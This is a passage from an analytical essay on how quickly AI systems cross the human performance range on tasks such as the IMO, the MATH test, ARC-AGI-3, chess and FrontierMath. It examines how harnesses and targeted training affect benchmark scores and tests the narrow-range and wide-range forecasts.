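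In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, said their systems had solved all six IMO problems. Only seven of the 666 human contestants solved all six. The companies said they received the problems after the human exam, ran their systems within a fixed time limit and without human help, and sent the answers to the IMO's organisers for grading.

The investor Deedy Das also reported perfect scores for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) explains that these results are weaker evidence because Das ran the tests himself and AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the answers.

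AI went from a silver medal to full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad in two years, but silver medallists are already near the top of the human range. They come from roughly the best quarter of contestants, whom each country selects from its best young mathematicians. Most adults would score zero. The contest also can't measure how far a machine is above the best contestant, since the maximum score is 42.

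The MATH test, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in 2021, provides a better scale for easier contest problems. A computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time IMO gold medallist scored 90%. The best language models then scored about 7%. Google's Minerva reached 50% in 2022, and OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% on a selection of the problems in 2024. By these figures, machines went from the student's level to the medallist's in about two years. This is the closest we have to a measured crossing time for language models, although each human level is based on one person's score and the student was far from a beginner.

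### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that people can solve on first meeting them, published in March 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it. At each step, a system receives a grid of 64 × 64 coloured squares and a list of legal moves, but it isn't told the rules or the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with first-time human players. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

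On the standard test setup, the best score on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish rose very quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Best score |
|---|---|
| March | 0.5% |
| Early July | 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Late July | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| September | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives a 99.9% score for Astra on the same day. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. On the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it had selected. The other harness preserved Astra's internal reasoning between moves and condensed long histories so it could reuse earlier work. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, adds that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. The news site EconoTimes (2026) still reported the same two scores in late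 October.

The harness can make a large difference to a model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the published games with the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping the model's reasoning between moves and summarising old material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model then scored 38.3%, and compares this with 7.8% on the unpublished games. OpenAI's word "tripled" suggests that the 38.3% was for the published games, since it is about three times 13.3% but nearly five times 7.8%.

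Zeng and colleagues got Sol to 95% on those games with a harness that made it write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program and use it to plan its moves. Nobody has verified their result, and they reran low-scoring games at a higher setting and kept the better score. Still, the same model scored 13%, 38% or 95% depending on the software around it.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rejects harnesses built specially for the test but accepts general settings available to every customer, as long as the company reports the settings and the cost. This rule is sensible for comparing products, but crossing times should be measured with the same kind of setup at both ends, so 0.5% should be compared with 62.7%, not 99.9%.

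Targeted training may also explain part of the rise. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and did worse than it on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. We would expect these results if Anthropic had trained on similar puzzles, but they don't show that it did.

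Even with a perfect setup, ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't show how long AI takes to cross the human range, because its baseline comes from people who have never seen the game and there are no champions to mark the top of the range. Most of the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% was therefore progress towards that range, not across it. Astra is probably inside the range now, since ARC Prize found that it used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. Nobody has measured how it compares with someone who has practised such games for years.

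### How long a test lasts

Developers design tests to be just too hard for current systems, because a test that every system passes, or fails completely for 20 years, isn't much use. The time systems take to go from a low score to a high one therefore depends on which problems the developers chose, and may have little to do with the human range.

Chess ratings can illustrate this. Suppose a program is tested in games against opponents all rated 2000. By the Elo formula, it would score 5% with a rating of about 1490 and 95% with a rating of about 2510. At the historical rate of 43 points a year, that rise would take about 24 years, while crossing the whole human range took 49. If the opponents were all rated 3500, going from 5% to 95% would take just as long, but the program would be above Carlsen's peak before it reached 95%.

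FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, is near the top of the human range. Almost everyone would score zero on it, probably including many professional mathematicians outside their own fields. The best AI score was about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch corrected the test in between, reducing this tier from 50 problems to 43, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise. These 14 months cover only the time AI took to learn to solve a certain kind of very hard problem, and leave out the time it took to get there from the level of a schoolchild.

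The research organisation METR instead measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

Time horizons are useful for tracking progress because they don't depend on a single test score, but they don't measure a crossing of the human range either. The people who set the times are all skilled, so none of them represents a beginner or the best expert in the world. A long task can be easy, like copying out a telephone directory. A person who can do an hour's work can usually do a week's work of the same kind, so people don't have time horizons that could mark the ends of a human range. METR also considers its results unreliable above 16 hours because it has too few tasks that long, so its scale has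 an upper limit, as any test does.

### Whether machines are crossing the range faster

The later crossings look much shorter. Chess, checkers and Go all took 30 years or more by AI Impacts' dates, while ImageNet took about three and the MATH test about two. But part of this pattern would appear even if crossings had not become faster, because we can only count the ones that have finished. If machines entered the human range on some task in 2012 and took as long as they did at chess, they would leave it in 2061, so we couldn't count that task yet.

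Recent crossings don't look uniformly short if we include the unfinished ones, as a fair count should. By 2020, AI Impacts had already placed robots in the "fumbling and slow" part of the human range for some kinds of manipulation, and robots are still far from the top. Self-driving cars have passed the average driver in some cities, but nobody has compared them with the best drivers.

General-purpose models are also still well inside the human range on some games. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's model Fable had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* in June, taking about 50 hours, not far from what a typical ten-year-old would need. In the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, which is harder, AI agents won six of ten games at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 two levels higher, far below the level of a top player with 50 hours' practice.

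The same blog found that mathematics was well ahead of its forecasts but that organising events and making videos were roughly on track. AI had solved every problem at the IMO, yet the blog had no example of a wedding that an AI system had planned by itself. Overall, milestones seemed to be arriving 30% to 50% faster than forecast in January. By its own account, the blog had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which favours AI, and had used two AI models for much of the scoring.

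Machines probably now cross the human range faster than they used to in mathematics and some kinds of image recognition, where people had already produced many examples and a computer can check the answers. The evidence doesn't show the same for tasks in general.

General training could be one reason the crossings have become shorter. Chess programmers had to improve each part of their programs by hand, while a language model can learn from everything people have written about mathematics. Google's silver-medal systems in 2024 were built for mathematics, but the systems that won gold a year later were general language models. Improving a general model also raises its performance on hundreds of tasks at once, so it can shorten many crossings.

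Another is spending. The chess record gives a rough idea of how much difference it could make. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* estimates, from games between versions of the program Stockfish, that faster computers account for 30% to 50% of the rise in ratings and better algorithms for the rest. Suppose this was true from the beginning and that computing power had grown twice as fast. The hardware's part of the yearly gain would double, and the crossing time would fall from 49 years to:

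49 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 38 years, or 49 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 33 years

Chess would still have taken more than ten times as long as ImageNet. Spending on computers doesn't explain the fast progress on ImageNet, because the winning network of 2012 ran on two graphics cards. Spending could explain much more of the recent progress in mathematics, but the companies that spend most on computing also use general training, so it's hard to separate the effects of the two.

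The choice of tasks also affects the crossing time. The five untrained ImageNet volunteers made fewer than four times as many errors as the practised person, whereas a chess beginner would need 160,000 games to score a point against Carlsen. These measures use different units, but the gap between untrained and practised people was probably much smaller in ImageNet than in chess. By the formula for crossing time, machines would have crossed a narrower range sooner even if they weren't improving any faster.

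Nobody has separated these explanations. One way to do so would be to measure how quickly successive general-purpose models, without special training or chess software, cross the human range on tasks with old records, such as chess and Go. If they did it in a few years, the width of the range couldn't explain the difference in speed, because earlier programs took decades to cross the same range.

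### Narrow range or wide range

No measured crossing was nearly as short as the one month Yudkowsky originally suggested. The shortest took one to four years, and they covered only part of what people can do. Under the narrow-range prediction, as Grace summarised it, AI wouldn't spend years being "employable but cognitively limited". Language models have been in roughly that position since 2022. People use them for paid work but still have to check much of what they produce.

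Bostrom's weaker claim was that machines should take less time to cross the human range than to reach it. Applied to individual tasks, the claim fails for all four games in AI Impacts' studies. Programs reached beginner level in chess and StarCraft almost immediately and then needed decades to reach the top. The claim holds for ImageNet, where machines took over 14 years to reach the bottom of the range and three to cross it.

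Bostrom's claim was about general intelligence, though. A chess program can start at beginner level because a programmer has given it the rules. General intelligence has no such set of rules, so ImageNet may be a better guide than chess. Language models are closer still to general intelligence, and their record so far is compatible with Bostrom's claim, since AI research had been going for more than 60 years before they could hold a conversation.

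The wide-range view fits games, as Alexander noticed, but mathematics is a problem for it. Mathematics is as recent a skill as chess, and people differ enormously at it, so his account implies that AI should cross the human range slowly. But on MATH, AI went from a reluctant student's level to a gold medallist's in about two years. Machines can cross even a very wide range in little time if they improve quickly enough.

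Under Moravec's paradox, machines should cross the human range quickly for recent skills and slowly for old ones. This prediction has the opposite problem, since it fits mathematics but not chess, checkers or Go. Both views use a skill's age to predict the crossing time, but the measured times for recent skills alone range from about two years to 49. The programming method seems to matter more than the skill's age.

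All these machines improved at the pace of human engineers, though AI has recently begun to help those engineers. AI Impacts accepted that its crossing times would be a poorer guide if machines started to make large improvements to themselves.
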